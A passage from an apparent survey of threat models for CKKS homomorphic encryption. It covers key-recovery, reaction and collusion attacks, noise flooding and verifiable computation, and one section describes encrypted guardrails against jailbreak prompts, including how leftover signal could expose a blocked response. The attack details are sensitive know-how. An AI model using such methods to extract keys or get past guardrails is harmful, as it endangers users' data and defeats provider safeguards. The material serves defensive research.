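Saengtong and colleagues argue that organisations subject to privacy regulation have little incentive to behave maliciously. That is plausible for any one hospital or bank, but a single careless participant could leak the key. Saengtong and colleagues expect between 2 and 100 organisations to take part. If each of 100 had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the key, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent.

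The usual remedy is to split the key so that several parties must cooperate to decrypt. This prevents one dishonest participant from giving the key away, but it makes decrypted results more sensitive, because a participant who sees them without holding the whole key has something to gain by combining them with the server's ciphertexts.

HE-OFT, the joint fine-tuning system of Kanpak and colleagues, illustrates the problem. In their main tests, ten organisations each hold a share of the key, and all ten must help to decrypt. When one of them submits a query, the server computes an encrypted label, and the organisations convert it into a ciphertext that only the querying organisation can decrypt. The attacker may control the server and up to nine organisations. If the querying organisation is among them, the attacker has both the ciphertext and the decrypted value.

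The exclusion therefore fails within the paper's own threat model. Kanpak and colleagues instead have every organisation add random noise to its part of the decryption. They acknowledge that the noise in their implementation is much smaller than their proof requires, so the theorem does not cover the configuration they measured.

Kanpak and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could average out that noise and recover the key by repeating the same query about 500,000 times. This works because the server's computation is deterministic, so an identical query produces an identical ciphertext, while the organisations add fresh noise each time. At 56 seconds per query, the fastest GPU time they project, the attack would take nearly 11 months on one GPU. The protocol allows clients to repeat queries, so the attacker would not be breaking any rule. They say a check for duplicate queries is required,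 and they recommend adding more noise.

HE-OFT also needs an honest server. The organisations cannot tell from a ciphertext whether it contains a label or a row of the secret model. Kanpak and colleagues prove that organisations willing to decrypt the label would be equally willing to decrypt the row.

### Joint and published statistics

Narasimhan's main examples fit survival models to the records of 235 lymphoma patients, divided among three simulated sites. In the version with threshold keys, each site encrypts a summary of its data, and an aggregator adds the ciphertexts. The aggregator sends the encrypted total to every site, collects a partial decryption from each, and combines them to recover the total.

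The aggregator now has a ciphertext and its decrypted value, although nobody has colluded or published anything. For some results, the sites have both as well. When they standardise their data, for instance, they receive encrypted totals and help to decrypt them, and the aggregator then sends them the decrypted totals so that they can calculate common means and standard deviations. Each party could then use the noise in the decrypted values to try to learn the joint key and read the other sites' summaries. Its success would depend on how much protective noise, if any, the partial decryptions contain.

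Fitting one model produces many such results. In the larger of the two examples, the aggregator reads a decrypted average in each of 112 rounds. Narasimhan notes that these values describe the group of patients, not individuals. This affects what the statistics reveal about patients, but not what the noise reveals about the key.

In the single-key version, the aggregator already holds the key, so it gains nothing from the attack. The risk comes from outsiders who obtain the encrypted total, perhaps by copying the aggregator's files, and then see its decrypted value in a report.

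### Raw output that leaves the client

A client can also unintentionally invalidate the exclusion by giving the provider decrypted values for ciphertexts that the provider's server may have stored. For example, someone might paste a full list of scores into a message to the provider's support desk, or the client application might upload scores so that the provider can monitor quality.

Sending the scores to a colleague who has no access to the ciphertexts does no harm in itself, but the colleague may forward them. The order of events does not matter, so a server that has kept a ciphertext for five years can combine it with a score that becomes public today. Changing the key would protect only what the client encrypts from then on.

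Users cannot be expected to know that the last digits of a risk score might endanger their other data. The software can help by displaying rounded results, discarding the raw ones, and leaving them out of logs and error reports.

### Labels and full-precision scores

Rounding greatly reduces the danger, because the published attack depends on the digits that rounding removes. In Narasimhan's results, the coefficients of the encrypted and unencrypted survival models differ by less than 5 × 10^−10. He prints them to seven decimal places, and the two columns are identical, so a reader who sees only the printed coefficients learns nothing about the noise.

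A label reveals even less. If it has C possible values, an attacker who does not see it can guess it correctly with probability 1/C. Any key-recovery attack that uses the label therefore also works without it, with at least 1/C of the original chance of success. Seeing the label can thus reduce security by at most log₂(C) bits.

For a classifier with 77 classes, this is 6.3 bits, so a scheme with 128 bits of security would retain at least 121. A token from Llama 3, whose vocabulary has 128,256 entries, could reduce security by up to 17 bits. This bound on the loss grows with each token, and after eight tokens it no longer guarantees any security. In practice, the loss should be far smaller, because most tokens match those a noiseless calculation would produce. When Kanpak and Unat repeated a 16-token run with a different secret key, they got the same 16 tokens.

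Kanpak and Unat nevertheless write that rounding to a token gives no protection, because the noise can determine the winner when two scores are nearly tied. They are right that rounding does not repair their proof, which cannot reproduce even a rare dependence on the noise. But they overstate the practical risk, since an occasional near tie reveals far less than thousands of scores at full precision. The risk grows if an attacker can choose the client's inputs to produce near ties on purpose, which the IND-CPA-D game allows.

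Rounding also has to happen before the attacker sees the value. HE-OFT returns only a label, but the organisation that sent the query gets that label by decrypting a noisy number and rounding it. If that organisation colludes with the server, it can keep the unrounded number. In an ordinary client-server system, the client can round the result privately and share only the label.

### What a threat-model statement has to specify

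A statement that the server is semi-honest does not give a reader enough information to check the exclusion. The reader also needs to know:

- who holds the secret key, including every copy and share;
- who can obtain the ciphertexts, including from logs, backups and network traffic;
- which decrypted values leave the client, to whom they go and with what precision;
- whether anything the client sends after decrypting depends on what it has read, including follow-up queries, retries and the decision to stop;
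- which parties may pool what they know;
- how many results the parties decrypt before they change the key.

Kanpak and Unat cover the client's behaviour best. They assume that "the client acts on no decrypted value where the server observes it", and they explicitly include retries. Saengtong and colleagues say who holds the key and rule out collusion, but they do not restrict what the organisations may do with the finished model, so anyone deploying pFedCKKS would have to add that restriction. Kanpak and colleagues specify the size of a possible coalition and the number of queries each client may make, which let them calculate that repeated queries were a threat.

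Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others. A reviewer can confirm from the protocol's message list that a client sends one encrypted query and nothing more. If the client application stays connected, the reviewer also has to inspect its error handling, logs and any data it reports to the provider. The reviewer cannot establish by inspection what a user will do with a score after reading it.

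## The view that passive threat models are too weak

A real server can make the client decrypt a ciphertext that the server constructed itself, because the client decrypts whatever the server returns, whether or not the model produced it. The attackers in the IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D games cannot do this, so critics of passive threat models conclude that neither definition describes a deployed system.

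*On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes* (2022), a survey of attacks on homomorphic encryption, describes a malicious cloud provider that returns a ciphertext that did not come from the requested computation. The client asks for the computation again if the decrypted result looks wrong, and carries on otherwise. Either way, the provider learns something about how the secret key acts on a ciphertext it chose.

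### From IND-CPA to IND-CCA2

Cryptographers model a malicious server by giving the attacker an oracle that accepts ciphertexts the attacker has made. "CCA" stands for chosen-ciphertext attack. In the table, the challenge is the encryption of one of the attacker's two messages.

| Notion | What the attacker may submit | What it learns | Unmodified CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Nothing | Nothing | Secure under the usual assumptions |
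| IND-CPA-D | Honestly produced ciphertexts whose results it already knows | Decrypted value | Insecure |
| IND-CVA (ciphertext verification) | Any ciphertext | Whether it is valid | Depends on what the client checks |
| IND-CCA1 | Any ciphertext, until it receives the challenge | Decrypted value | Insecure |
| vCCA | Any ciphertext before the challenge; afterwards, any that does not derive from the challenge | Decrypted value | Insecure |
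| vCCA-D | Any ciphertext, unless its result would tell the two challenge messages apart | Decrypted value | Insecure |
| IND-CCA2 | Any ciphertext except the challenge itself | Decrypted value | Impossible for every homomorphic scheme |

IND-CCA2 is the usual goal for ordinary public-key encryption. A homomorphic scheme cannot reach it, because an attacker can always add 1 to the challenge ciphertext, have the sum decrypted and subtract 1. Refusing to decrypt a few more ciphertexts would not help, since the attacker has endless other computations to choose from. The ability to change a message by computing on its ciphertext is called malleability, and the server needs it to run the model.

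Malleability does not rule out IND-CCA1, because the attacker loses access to the decryption oracle before seeing the challenge. Some schemes that support only one operation achieve IND-CCA1. The practical fully homomorphic schemes do not, because their evaluation keys are encryptions of functions of the secret key, and an attacker can use the oracle to decrypt one. The survey also examined schemes without such keys and found that an attacker with a decryption oracle could recover the secret key of every one.

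In *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, a thread on OpenFHE's support forum, a user called Svetlana asked how many queries an attacker of this kind would need against CKKS. The person who replied said one, but added that nobody can say how easy an attack would be in practice without a concrete model of the attacker and the system.

In 2024, Manulis and Nguyen proposed vCCA, a security goal stronger than IND-CCA1 that homomorphic schemes can still achieve. Brzuska and colleagues extended it to approximate schemes as vCCA-D.

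For exact schemes, the security notions other than ciphertext verification can be ordered from weakest to strongest. IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent and the weakest, followed by IND-CCA1, then vCCA and vCCA-D, which are also equivalent, and finally IND-CCA2.

For approximate schemes such as CKKS, Brzuska and colleagues prove that neither vCCA nor IND-CPA-D security implies the other. An IND-CPA-D attacker may multiply the challenge ciphertext by an encrypted zero and see the decryption, including its noise, because the exact answer is 0 for both messages. A vCCA attacker may not request this decryption, because the product derives from the challenge, but can submit malformed ciphertexts, which an IND-CPA-D attacker cannot.

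Neither IND-CCA1 nor IND-CPA-D implies the other, for the same reasons. A vCCA attacker can do everything an IND-CCA1 attacker can, so a scheme that meets vCCA but not IND-CPA-D also meets IND-CCA1. The artificial scheme described earlier, in which one published ciphertext decrypts to the secret key, meets IND-CPA-D but not IND-CCA1. vCCA-D is stronger than both vCCA and IND-CPA-D, and Brzuska and colleagues call it the strongest notion of this kind that approximate schemes are known to achieve.

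Ciphertext verification does not fit into a single ranking of attacks by strength. The survey cites a result by Loftus and colleagues that a scheme can meet IND-CCA1 and still fail against an attacker who can check ciphertexts after receiving the challenge. Conversely, a verification oracle doesn't help against a scheme whose decryption accepts every ciphertext, as most homomorphic schemes do. CKKS decryption always outputs numbers, so the oracle in the formal game would always return "valid". The danger comes from the application around CKKS, which may reject numbers that make no sense.

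### Key recovery from a one-bit response

A reaction attack uses the client's visible response to ciphertexts that the attacker made. Daniel Bleichenbacher used such responses against an RSA encryption standard in 1998. In October 2026, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, reported the first such attack to recover a full CKKS key with a practical number of queries. It has four preconditions:

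- The client decrypts ciphertexts that the server supplies, without establishing how the server produced them.
- The client tests whether the decrypted values lie in an expected range.
- The outcome affects something the server can see, such as a retry, an error or the next message.
- The client has published an encryption key and enough rotation keys for the server to move a polynomial's coefficients into a ciphertext's slots, the positions that hold its numbers.

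The client generates its keys honestly, and the server never sees a decrypted value. It learns one bit per ciphertext: accepted or rejected.

Bootstrapping normally needs rotation keys of this kind, so an encrypted language model would probably meet the last condition, though a shallow classifier with keys for one fixed calculation might not. The range test is ordinary defensive programming. A client might decode a classifier's scores, find one far too large, assume the response was damaged and resend the query.

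Bian and colleagues ran the attack against the Lattigo library with several kinds of secret key:

| Ring dimension | Secret key | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Ternary | 6,832 |
| 16,384 | Ternary | 27,313 |
| 65,536 | Ternary | 109,232 |
| 4,096 | Sparse, 32 non-zero coefficients | 338 |
| 65,536 | Sparse, 128 non-zero coefficients | 1,801 |

They recovered the complete key in all 160 main runs with ternary secrets, which took more than three million queries in total. They also succeeded in all 515 runs of a test that varied the distribution of the secret. At dimension 65,536, a typical run with a ternary secret took 142 minutes on one processor thread.

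These query counts are close to the minimum. A coefficient that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, so a secret with 4,096 coefficients contains about 6,492 bits. Each response reveals at most one bit. An attacker who relied only on the responses would therefore need at least 6,492 queries on average, and Bian and colleagues needed only 5 per cent more. Sparse secrets contain less information and take far fewer queries. For these, the attackers also completed the recovery with a lattice calculation on the public key, which took 25 minutes when 128 coefficients were non-zero.

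The researchers ran all the experiments on their own machines with keys they had generated. The results are strong evidence about what the responses reveal, but they do not show how many deployed clients give such responses. The running times are also for a client that answers immediately. If an automated client processed ten responses a second, the 109,232 queries would take about three hours. A person who made 100 requests a day would need three years to supply them, or 18 days for the sparse secret with 128 non-zero coefficients.

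Bian and colleagues' contribution is to make the attack work despite CKKS's approximate decryption, with close to the fewest possible queries. They do not claim that the attack's existence is surprising. Earlier researchers had recovered keys from exact schemes in similar ways, and Michael Walter had pointed out in 2022 that a ciphertext-verification oracle is devastating for any encryption of this type.

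### Why the attack falls outside IND-CPA-D

Bian and colleagues call their reaction-attack setting incomparable with IND-CPA-D because each attacker has a power that the other lacks. The IND-CPA-D attacker sees complete decrypted values, but only for ciphertexts from honest encryption and evaluation. The reaction attacker can submit any ciphertext, but learns only whether the client accepts it.

A client can therefore be safe from one attack and exposed to the other. If a client decrypts only ciphertexts that it can verify as honest results, a reaction attack would fail, but an observer could still use Li and Micciancio's attack if the client published those results at full precision. Another client might add enough noise to its published results to stop that attack, but still leak its key by retrying whenever the server returned a strange result.

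Noise of the usual size does not prevent the reaction attack, because it is small compared with the messages. In the configuration Bian and colleagues tested, the client accepted values of magnitude up to 1. They calculate that hiding the reaction would require noise of magnitude at least 3, which would make the client reject honestly computed results too.

The attack breaks neither RLWE nor the IND-CPA proof. A client that follows Kanpak and Unat's rule against visibly acting on decrypted values gives the server no response to exploit. Many threat-model statements specify only that the server is semi-honest, which formally excludes the attack but doesn't warn developers to avoid retries.

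### Uniform responses and query limits

As their first countermeasure, Bian and colleagues recommend that the client send the same response whether or not the result passes its check, and handle any failure internally. This requires almost no extra computation and leaves the encrypted model unchanged.

Hiding the outcome may be harder in a product. Even if the software suppresses error messages, a user who receives nonsense will want to ask again, and a program that depends on the answer may stop. Either reaction could reveal that the answer was not useful. Bian and colleagues leave open how to design a check that permits legitimate retries without leaking the outcome.

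If some reaction is unavoidable, they advise limiting the number of reactions under each key and monitoring how often the client rejects results. The attack causes many rejections, so it should stand out from normal use. Checking for repeated ciphertexts would not detect it, because each query looks like a fresh encryption.

The right limit depends heavily on the secret. After 10,000 one-bit responses, most of the information in a ternary secret of dimension 65,536 would still be unknown, but the attack needs less than a fifth of that number for the sparse secret in the table. A limit must also leave a safety margin, because an attacker who has found enough of the key can calculate the rest without further queries. Devices that share a key must also share one count.

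### Malicious clients and collusion

Clients can cheat too, and they usually target the model. The risk is greatest in hybrid protocols, where the client takes part in the middle of the computation and can send back altered values. *CRISP*, a paper by Fang, Zheng and Gu from the 2026 NDSS security conference, cites earlier work on the MUSE system, which showed that a malicious client could recover all of a model's parameters from a protocol built for semi-honest parties. The client needed far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only a model's predictions.

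The defences make the client prove that it is passing on the right values. The server attaches a message authentication code, a tag that the client cannot forge, and checks it later. MUSE needed about 15 times the resources of the semi-honest protocol it was based on. Its successor SIMC cut communication by a factor of more than 28. CRISP cuts communication by up to another 94 per cent and inference time by up to 43 per cent. Part of this reduction comes from CKKS's ability to encrypt complex numbers. Most systems leave the imaginary part unused, but CRISP puts the tag there and processes the number and its tag in one operation.

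Fang and colleagues found that SIMC, a system designed to protect against malicious clients, could expose the inputs and outputs of a network's intermediate layers when combined with certain optimisations. In an experiment on one layer, they used such values to recover the layer's weights with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an attack in which a client colludes with a malicious server. A company rents the server from a third party to run its encrypted model. The client and the company each hold a key, and decrypting a result requires both. The server returns encrypted model parameters in place of the prediction. The company cannot tell the difference, so it helps decrypt them, and the client reads them. Repeating this reveals the rest of the parameters.

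To detect cheating by the server, they propose hiding test inputs among the client's data. The company reserves some positions in the ciphertext for inputs whose correct outputs it knows, and shuffles the positions so that the server cannot identify the tests. Before helping to decrypt the prediction, the company checks the test outputs without seeing the client's result. For a model with about 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that cheating would go undetected with probability 1.51 × 10^−28, and that the tests would use 0.2 per cent of the ciphertext's capacity.

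This takes very little work because the company samples the computation instead of verifying all of it. The guarantee depends on keeping the test positions secret. The company stops the protocol when a test fails. If the server can see that, it receives the kind of accept-or-reject signal that reaction attacks use. Anyone adapting the method would have to work out what that signal reveals.

### Harmful prompts that the server cannot read

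A client can follow the encryption protocol and still misuse the model. Providers of language models often use guardrails, programs that look for harmful requests or responses, but under encryption the provider can read neither. *HE-Guardrail* therefore assumes a semi-honest server and a client that may send any prompt, including a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

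The proposed solution is to run the guardrail under encryption as well. It produces an encrypted number g, close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then combines the model's response Y with a prepared refusal R:

Z = g·Y + (1 − g)·R + (1 − g)·ξ

where ξ is random noise that only the server knows. If g is 1, the client receives Y. If g is 0, it receives the refusal with some noise.

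The noise is necessary because g is only approximate. If g were 0.01 for a blocked request, one per cent of the model's answer would remain in the result. The client's software would display the refusal, but a malicious client could read the blocked token from the decrypted numbers. The noise hides this remnant because it is larger.

In the designers' tests with Llama 3 8B, encrypted versions of three guardrails blocked jailbreaks almost as well as the ordinary versions. They also inherit the originals' weaknesses, including difficulty with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Because the decision stays encrypted, the provider does not learn when it has blocked a request, so it cannot suspend an account after repeated harmful requests, as an ordinary service could.

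### Proving that the server computed honestly

Verifiable computation aims to remove the need to trust the server. The server returns its result with a proof that it applied the agreed function to the client's ciphertexts, and the client checks the proof before decrypting. A server that substituted a model that needs less computation, or a specially made ciphertext, could not produce a valid proof. If anyone can check the proof, the server can predict whether the client will accept it, so it learns nothing new from the client's decision.

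Brzuska and colleagues combine such proofs with homomorphic encryption in several constructions. In one, the client signs each fresh ciphertext. The server then proves that it produced its result by running a permitted computation on signed ciphertexts, and decryption fails without a valid proof. This limits a malicious server to honestly produced ciphertexts, as in the IND-CPA-D game.

The construction achieves vCCA-D only if the underlying scheme meets IND-CPA-D. Unmodified CKKS does not, so a proof of honest computation would not make it safe to publish decrypted results. The proof confirms where the ciphertext came from but does not remove the noise from the decrypted result.

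Other constructions have further drawbacks. One lets anyone encrypt with a public key, but attaches a second ciphertext containing the message and the randomness used to encrypt it. The client then needs all the input ciphertexts again to check the result. An older method, which encrypts each message twice under different keys, requires exact decryption, so it does not work for CKKS. Brzuska and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions may be too slow for general computation and see more promise in narrow tasks such as averaging.

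The proofs take a lot of computation because most proof systems work with numbers in large finite fields, whereas CKKS works with long polynomials and repeatedly rounds them. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) report that a single ring element takes up 100 to 600 kilobytes. Their system works directly with these polynomials. They estimated its performance on three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The networks classify 4,096 samples at once and need 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications.

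Proving that the rounding was correct is the slowest part, and took between 1 minute 24 seconds and 5 minutes 54 seconds for the three networks on one processor thread. An earlier system by an overlapping team needed an estimated 25 seconds per multiplication on 48 threads, or at least 80 minutes for the largest network. The new proofs are still large, and one component is about 160 MiB. Cascudo and colleagues measured the rounding proofs from start to finish but estimated the other parts from their building blocks, and left a detailed analysis of the client's checking time for later work.

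Proving 192 multiplications in six minutes works out to a little under two seconds per multiplication. Kanpak and Unat's GPT-2 implementation needs 1,072 bootstraps per token, so if proving a bootstrap took no longer than proving one multiplication, the proof for each token would take about 33 minutes on one thread. The actual time would be longer, because a bootstrap contains many multiplications and Kanpak and Unat use a ring dimension eight times larger. More threads would help, but proofs for encrypted language models still require far more computation than those for small classifiers.

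Proofs for unencrypted models are much more advanced. *Sable* (2026) cites earlier systems that proved an inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. It also lists other kinds of evidence, including trusted hardware, repeating the computation elsewhere and statistical fingerprints. These can have lower overhead, but only a cryptographic proof relies solely on cryptographic assumptions.

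Constructing the proof inside the encryption, about the plaintext values, might save work, but Cascudo and colleagues explain that this approach does not support approximate schemes such as CKKS. The client would also have to decrypt the proof to check it, so seeing whether the client accepts or rejects it could again help an attacker.

### The case for keeping the semi-honest model

Even Fang and colleagues accept MUSE's argument that a provider's reputation keeps it honest. CRISP therefore assumes a semi-honest server, but it defends against malicious clients because clients can be anyone. A contract can add a financial penalty for cheating.

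Deterrence works only if someone is likely to notice the cheating. This is plausible for reaction attacks, because a server that had to provoke thousands of responses, most of them rejections, would risk exposure long before it recovered a ternary key of dimension 65,536. The deterrence argument is weaker for the attack in SONNI, because the model's owner sees nothing unusual, and for an intruder, who has no reputation to lose.

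Designers can also limit the number of queries and what each one reveals, as Kanpak and colleagues do in HE-OFT. Their system returns only labels because a client that received scores for inputs of its choice could recover the shared final layer from d + 1 answers, where d is the number of features. Their security analysis assumes an honest server but allows clients, even a majority of them, to deviate from the protocol, as long as those clients are too few to decrypt.

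The strongest argument for the semi-honest model is that verification requires a lot of extra computation. If a client sends a single query and never visibly reacts to the answer, a proof would protect only the accuracy of the result, which may or may not justify that overhead. If the client does react, making its responses uniform takes much less work than proving the whole computation. Bian and colleagues also regard uniform responses and monitoring as the most practical defence, although they consider it overly optimistic to assume an honest-but-curious server.

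Uniform responses do not help when the decrypted value itself is the target, as it can be in SONNI and HE-OFT. These systems need either evidence of how the server produced the ciphertext or a trusted server.

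## Whether added noise can make decrypted results safe to share

Some clients, such as hospitals that compute joint statistics, have to share what they decrypt. They can protect themselves by noise flooding, which means adding fresh random noise to a decrypted result before anyone else sees it. The new noise masks the noise tied to the key but makes the result less precise. If the client loses only a few digits, it can share results safely and they remain nearly as precise, but if it loses most of them, designers will continue to keep decrypted results private and leave the attack out of their threat models.

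### Masking the key

Anyone who has a ciphertext (a, b) and its decrypted value m + e can calculate a·s exactly and solve for the key s. If the client uses flooding, it adds fresh noise f and releases m + e + f, so the same calculation gives only a·s + f. That is again an RLWE sample, so finding the key should be hard if f is large enough.

Preventing key recovery is a weaker goal than IND-CPA-D. In the key-recovery game, KR-D, the attacker has the same oracles but encrypts only messages it knows, and it wins only by producing the whole secret key. How much precision a client must give up depends heavily on which guarantee it wants.

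### Averaging over repeated decryptions

If a client decrypts the same ciphertext k times and adds independent noise with standard deviation σ each time, the noise in the average of the k results has a standard deviation of only σ/√k. A standard deviation of 1,000 falls to 10 after 10,000 decryptions and to 1 after a million. Kanpak and colleagues warn of this repeated-query attack in HE-OFT.

Li and Micciancio suggested calculating the added noise from the ciphertext and a secret, so that decrypting the same ciphertext twice gives the same answer, and HElib adopted this idea. But Guo, Nabokov and colleagues found in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) that it gives no extra protection. Different ciphertexts computed from the same original get different added noise, but they all carry multiples of the original's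 noise, so an attacker can still average out the added noise.

In their HElib tests, the ring dimension was 8,192 and the masking noise had a standard deviation of about 1,230. By their formula, two million decryptions would reduce that to less than 1. They conclude that HElib does not meet IND-CPA-D but still resists key recovery if it tracks the worst possible error, because the attack takes millions of decryptions. This gives an automated service limited protection, since at ten results a second it would release two million in less than three days.

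The amount of noise therefore has to depend on how many results the client will release under one key, and the client must not release more than that.

### How much noise is enough

Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell used differential privacy in a 2022 paper to work out how much noise is sufficient. In statistics, an agency using differential privacy adds noise to a published figure so that it looks almost the same whether or not a particular person's record is in the database. Li and colleagues instead compare the exact answer m with the decrypted value m + e. If nobody can tell which of the two the client added its noise to, releasing the result reveals no more than if the client had added the noise to m. The IND-CPA-D attacker already knows m, so the attacker learns nothing new from the released result, and the proof for exact schemes applies.

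They measure how well the noise blurs the two cases by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it is

D = d² / (2σ²)

Let t be the error bound, the furthest that a decrypted value can be from the exact answer. Suppose the client will release q results and wants κ bits of IND-CPA-D security. According to the theorem, it is enough to keep D below 2^(−κ−7)/q for each result, provided that the original scheme has κ + 8 bits of IND-CPA security. Solving for σ gives

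σ = 8 · √q · 2^(κ/2) · t

For CKKS, there is a further factor of √n, where n is the ring dimension, because every coordinate of the result can contain an error.

Each doubling of the noise removes one bit of precision. The noise doubles when the error bound doubles, when the number of results quadruples, or when the security level rises by two bits, so 128-bit security alone removes 64 bits of precision. Kluczniak and Santato's figures were so high because the noise they add to hide a provider's model follows nearly the same formula.

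Li and colleagues argue that 128 bits is more than this part of the system needs. Cryptographers ask for 128 bits to leave a margin for faster computers and better algorithms, but neither helps an attacker distinguish two nearly identical distributions from a limited number of samples. They therefore propose (c, s)-security. For every attacker, either the running time divided by the advantage is at least 2^c, or the advantage is at most 2^−s however much computing power the attacker has. The number of bits lost then depends on s instead of κ:

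s/2 + ½ log₂(24·q·n)

Their worked example takes c = 128, s = 64, q = 1,024 and n = 32,768, and starts from a CKKS configuration with 133 bits of IND-CPA security. The loss is

32 + 2.29 + 5 + 7.5 = 46.79 bits

where the terms come from s, the constant 24, q and n. The added noise is about 120 trillion times the error bound.

Suppose the error bound is 2^10 in the scaled integers that CKKS works with, and the client wants an answer accurate to about 16 binary places. A scaling factor of 2^26 would be enough without flooding, but flooding raises the required factor to about 2^73.

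To one decimal place, these are the losses that Li and colleagues calculated for other choices of s and q at the same dimension:

| Statistical security s | 1 result | 32 results | 1,024 results | 32,768 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| 80 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 64 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| 32 | 25.8 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 33.3 |

The number of results affects the amount of noise needed much less than the security level does. Increasing the number of results from one to 32,768 takes 7.5 more bits of noise, while increasing s from 64 to 128 takes 32 more.

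For an attacker who always guesses, the advantage in these definitions is the square of the one defined earlier, so s = 64 allows an ordinary advantage of up to 2^−32, or about one in four billion, rather than 2^−64. An attacker also gets a new chance with every new key. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a larger s for protocols that will run many times.

### Fitting the noise into a computer's arithmetic

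Whether a client can spare 47 bits depends on both the library and the application. Li and colleagues note that many machine-learning applications need 32 bits of precision. A library with 64-bit precision then has 32 bits left to cover both the computation's error and the flooding noise. That would limit s to about 32, which they consider too low for most uses. If the application needs only 8 or 16 bits, s can be about 80 or 64.

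With 128-bit precision, even an application that needs 32 bits has 96 left, which is enough for the conservative choice of s = 128. According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *Appropriate error parameters for the noise flooding*, that library's 128-bit version causes about a fourfold slowdown and easily leaves room for the 47 bits in the worked example. That slowdown is unwelcome on top of the 10,000-fold slowdown of encrypted inference, but it isn't prohibitive.

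### A machine-checked proof

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues had the Rocq proof assistant check the central argument. Their theorem is

Pr(attacker wins) ≤ β + √(q·n) / (2γ)

where β bounds the chance of winning the IND-CPA game against the scheme without flooding, and γ is the standard deviation of the flooding noise divided by the error bound. In the worked example, γ is 2^46.79, so the last term is about 2^−35, or one in 42 billion.

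The loss grows with the square root of q because Lee and colleagues add up KL divergences and convert the total to a probability only once, at the end, which takes a square root. Adding the divergences is valid even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. A simpler proof would replace the q answers with simulated ones and add up the attacker's chances of noticing each replacement. The loss would then be q√n/(2γ), and a client that released 1,024 results would need 32 times as much noise, or five more bits.

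The proof, checked in Rocq, shows that enough noise gives security when the error bound is correct. It assumes that the bound holds with certainty, and it does not verify that CKKS satisfies its assumptions or provide concrete parameters. It also does not show that a library calculates the bound correctly, and the practical attacks on noise flooding exploit mistakes in that calculation.

### Why noise matched to the actual error leaks information

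Because worst-case error bounds are pessimistic, PALISADE, OpenFHE's predecessor, measured the error in each result and added only as much noise as that result needed. CKKS can hold complex numbers, but PALISADE encoded only real ones, so any imaginary part in a decrypted result had to be noise. PALISADE used the size of the imaginary part to estimate the noise in the real part.

The size of the error depends on the data. When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, the new error includes each message multiplied by the other ciphertext's noise, so larger messages produce larger errors. If the client adjusts the flooding noise to match the size of the error, the released result reveals something about the size of the hidden inputs.

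Li and colleagues tested this on PALISADE with the function x₁² − x₂. The exact answer is 0 when both inputs are 0, and also when they are 100 and 10,000. With 1,024 numbers in each ciphertext, the largest value in the decrypted result averaged about 0.0000001 in the first case and 0.000019 in the second. The second average is roughly 175 times larger, so an attacker could easily tell which pair of inputs the client had encrypted.

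This breaks IND-CPA-D but does not reveal the key. Li and colleagues constructed an artificial scheme in which the same approach does leak the key, but found no way to do this with CKKS. They left open whether the leak from CKKS is limited to the size of the inputs.

Because the error depends on the data, Gaussian flooding also needs a minimum amount of noise. Even when the amount of added noise is fixed, an attacker can compare two computations that have the same answer but errors of different sizes. Li and colleagues prove that κ-bit IND-CPA-D security requires at least about κ/4 bits of noise, while κ/2 is known to be enough. Both bounds grow in proportion to κ, which is why they call them nearly matching, but the gap at practical sizes is wide and leaves a lot of room for better proofs or methods. The lower bound also subtracts 1.5·log₂(n), so for κ = 128 and n = 32,768 it is about 9.5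 bits, ignoring constants, while the upper bound is about 74.

### The dispute over typical error

Guo and colleagues examined another way to save precision, in which the client sets the flooding noise based on the error a computation typically produces. Typical error is much smaller than the worst case because independent errors partly cancel. The sum of a million ciphertexts with independent noise is typically about 1,000 times as noisy as one of them. But if someone adds a ciphertext to itself a million times, nothing cancels and the noise is a million times larger, so an estimate based on independent inputs would be 1,000 times too low.

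Their attack on OpenFHE has these preconditions:

- The attacker chooses which function the server computes and can use the same ciphertext in it many times.
- The client sets its flooding noise from typical or measured error.
- The attacker has the ciphertext of the result and sees its decrypted value at high precision.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues applied the same function when they estimated the noise and when they ran the attack. They report that the library's estimate grew with the square root of the number of additions, while the actual noise grew in proportion to the number itself. At a ring dimension of 16,384, they recovered the key from a single shared result in all 100 runs, each taking about a minute on a desktop computer. A higher level of statistical security would not have prevented the recovery, since it would have made the attack only slightly longer.

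In another experiment, the client estimated the noise for a sum of 15 ciphertexts, but the attacker had the server add up 2^45 copies (about 35 trillion), which is quick with repeated doubling. This also revealed the key. HElib's default settings resisted both attacks because the library tracks worst-case error, but developers can use a library function to replace this bound with one from their own tests, which could remove the protection. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who shares decrypted results should use worst-case bounds, though they acknowledge that this can reduce performance considerably.

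Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that the attacks "misuse the library" by estimating the noise for one circuit and then running a different, incompatible one. They have a stake in the question, since three of the four also co-wrote the paper that introduced OpenFHE. One of those three, Micciancio, also helped discover the original attack on CKKS.

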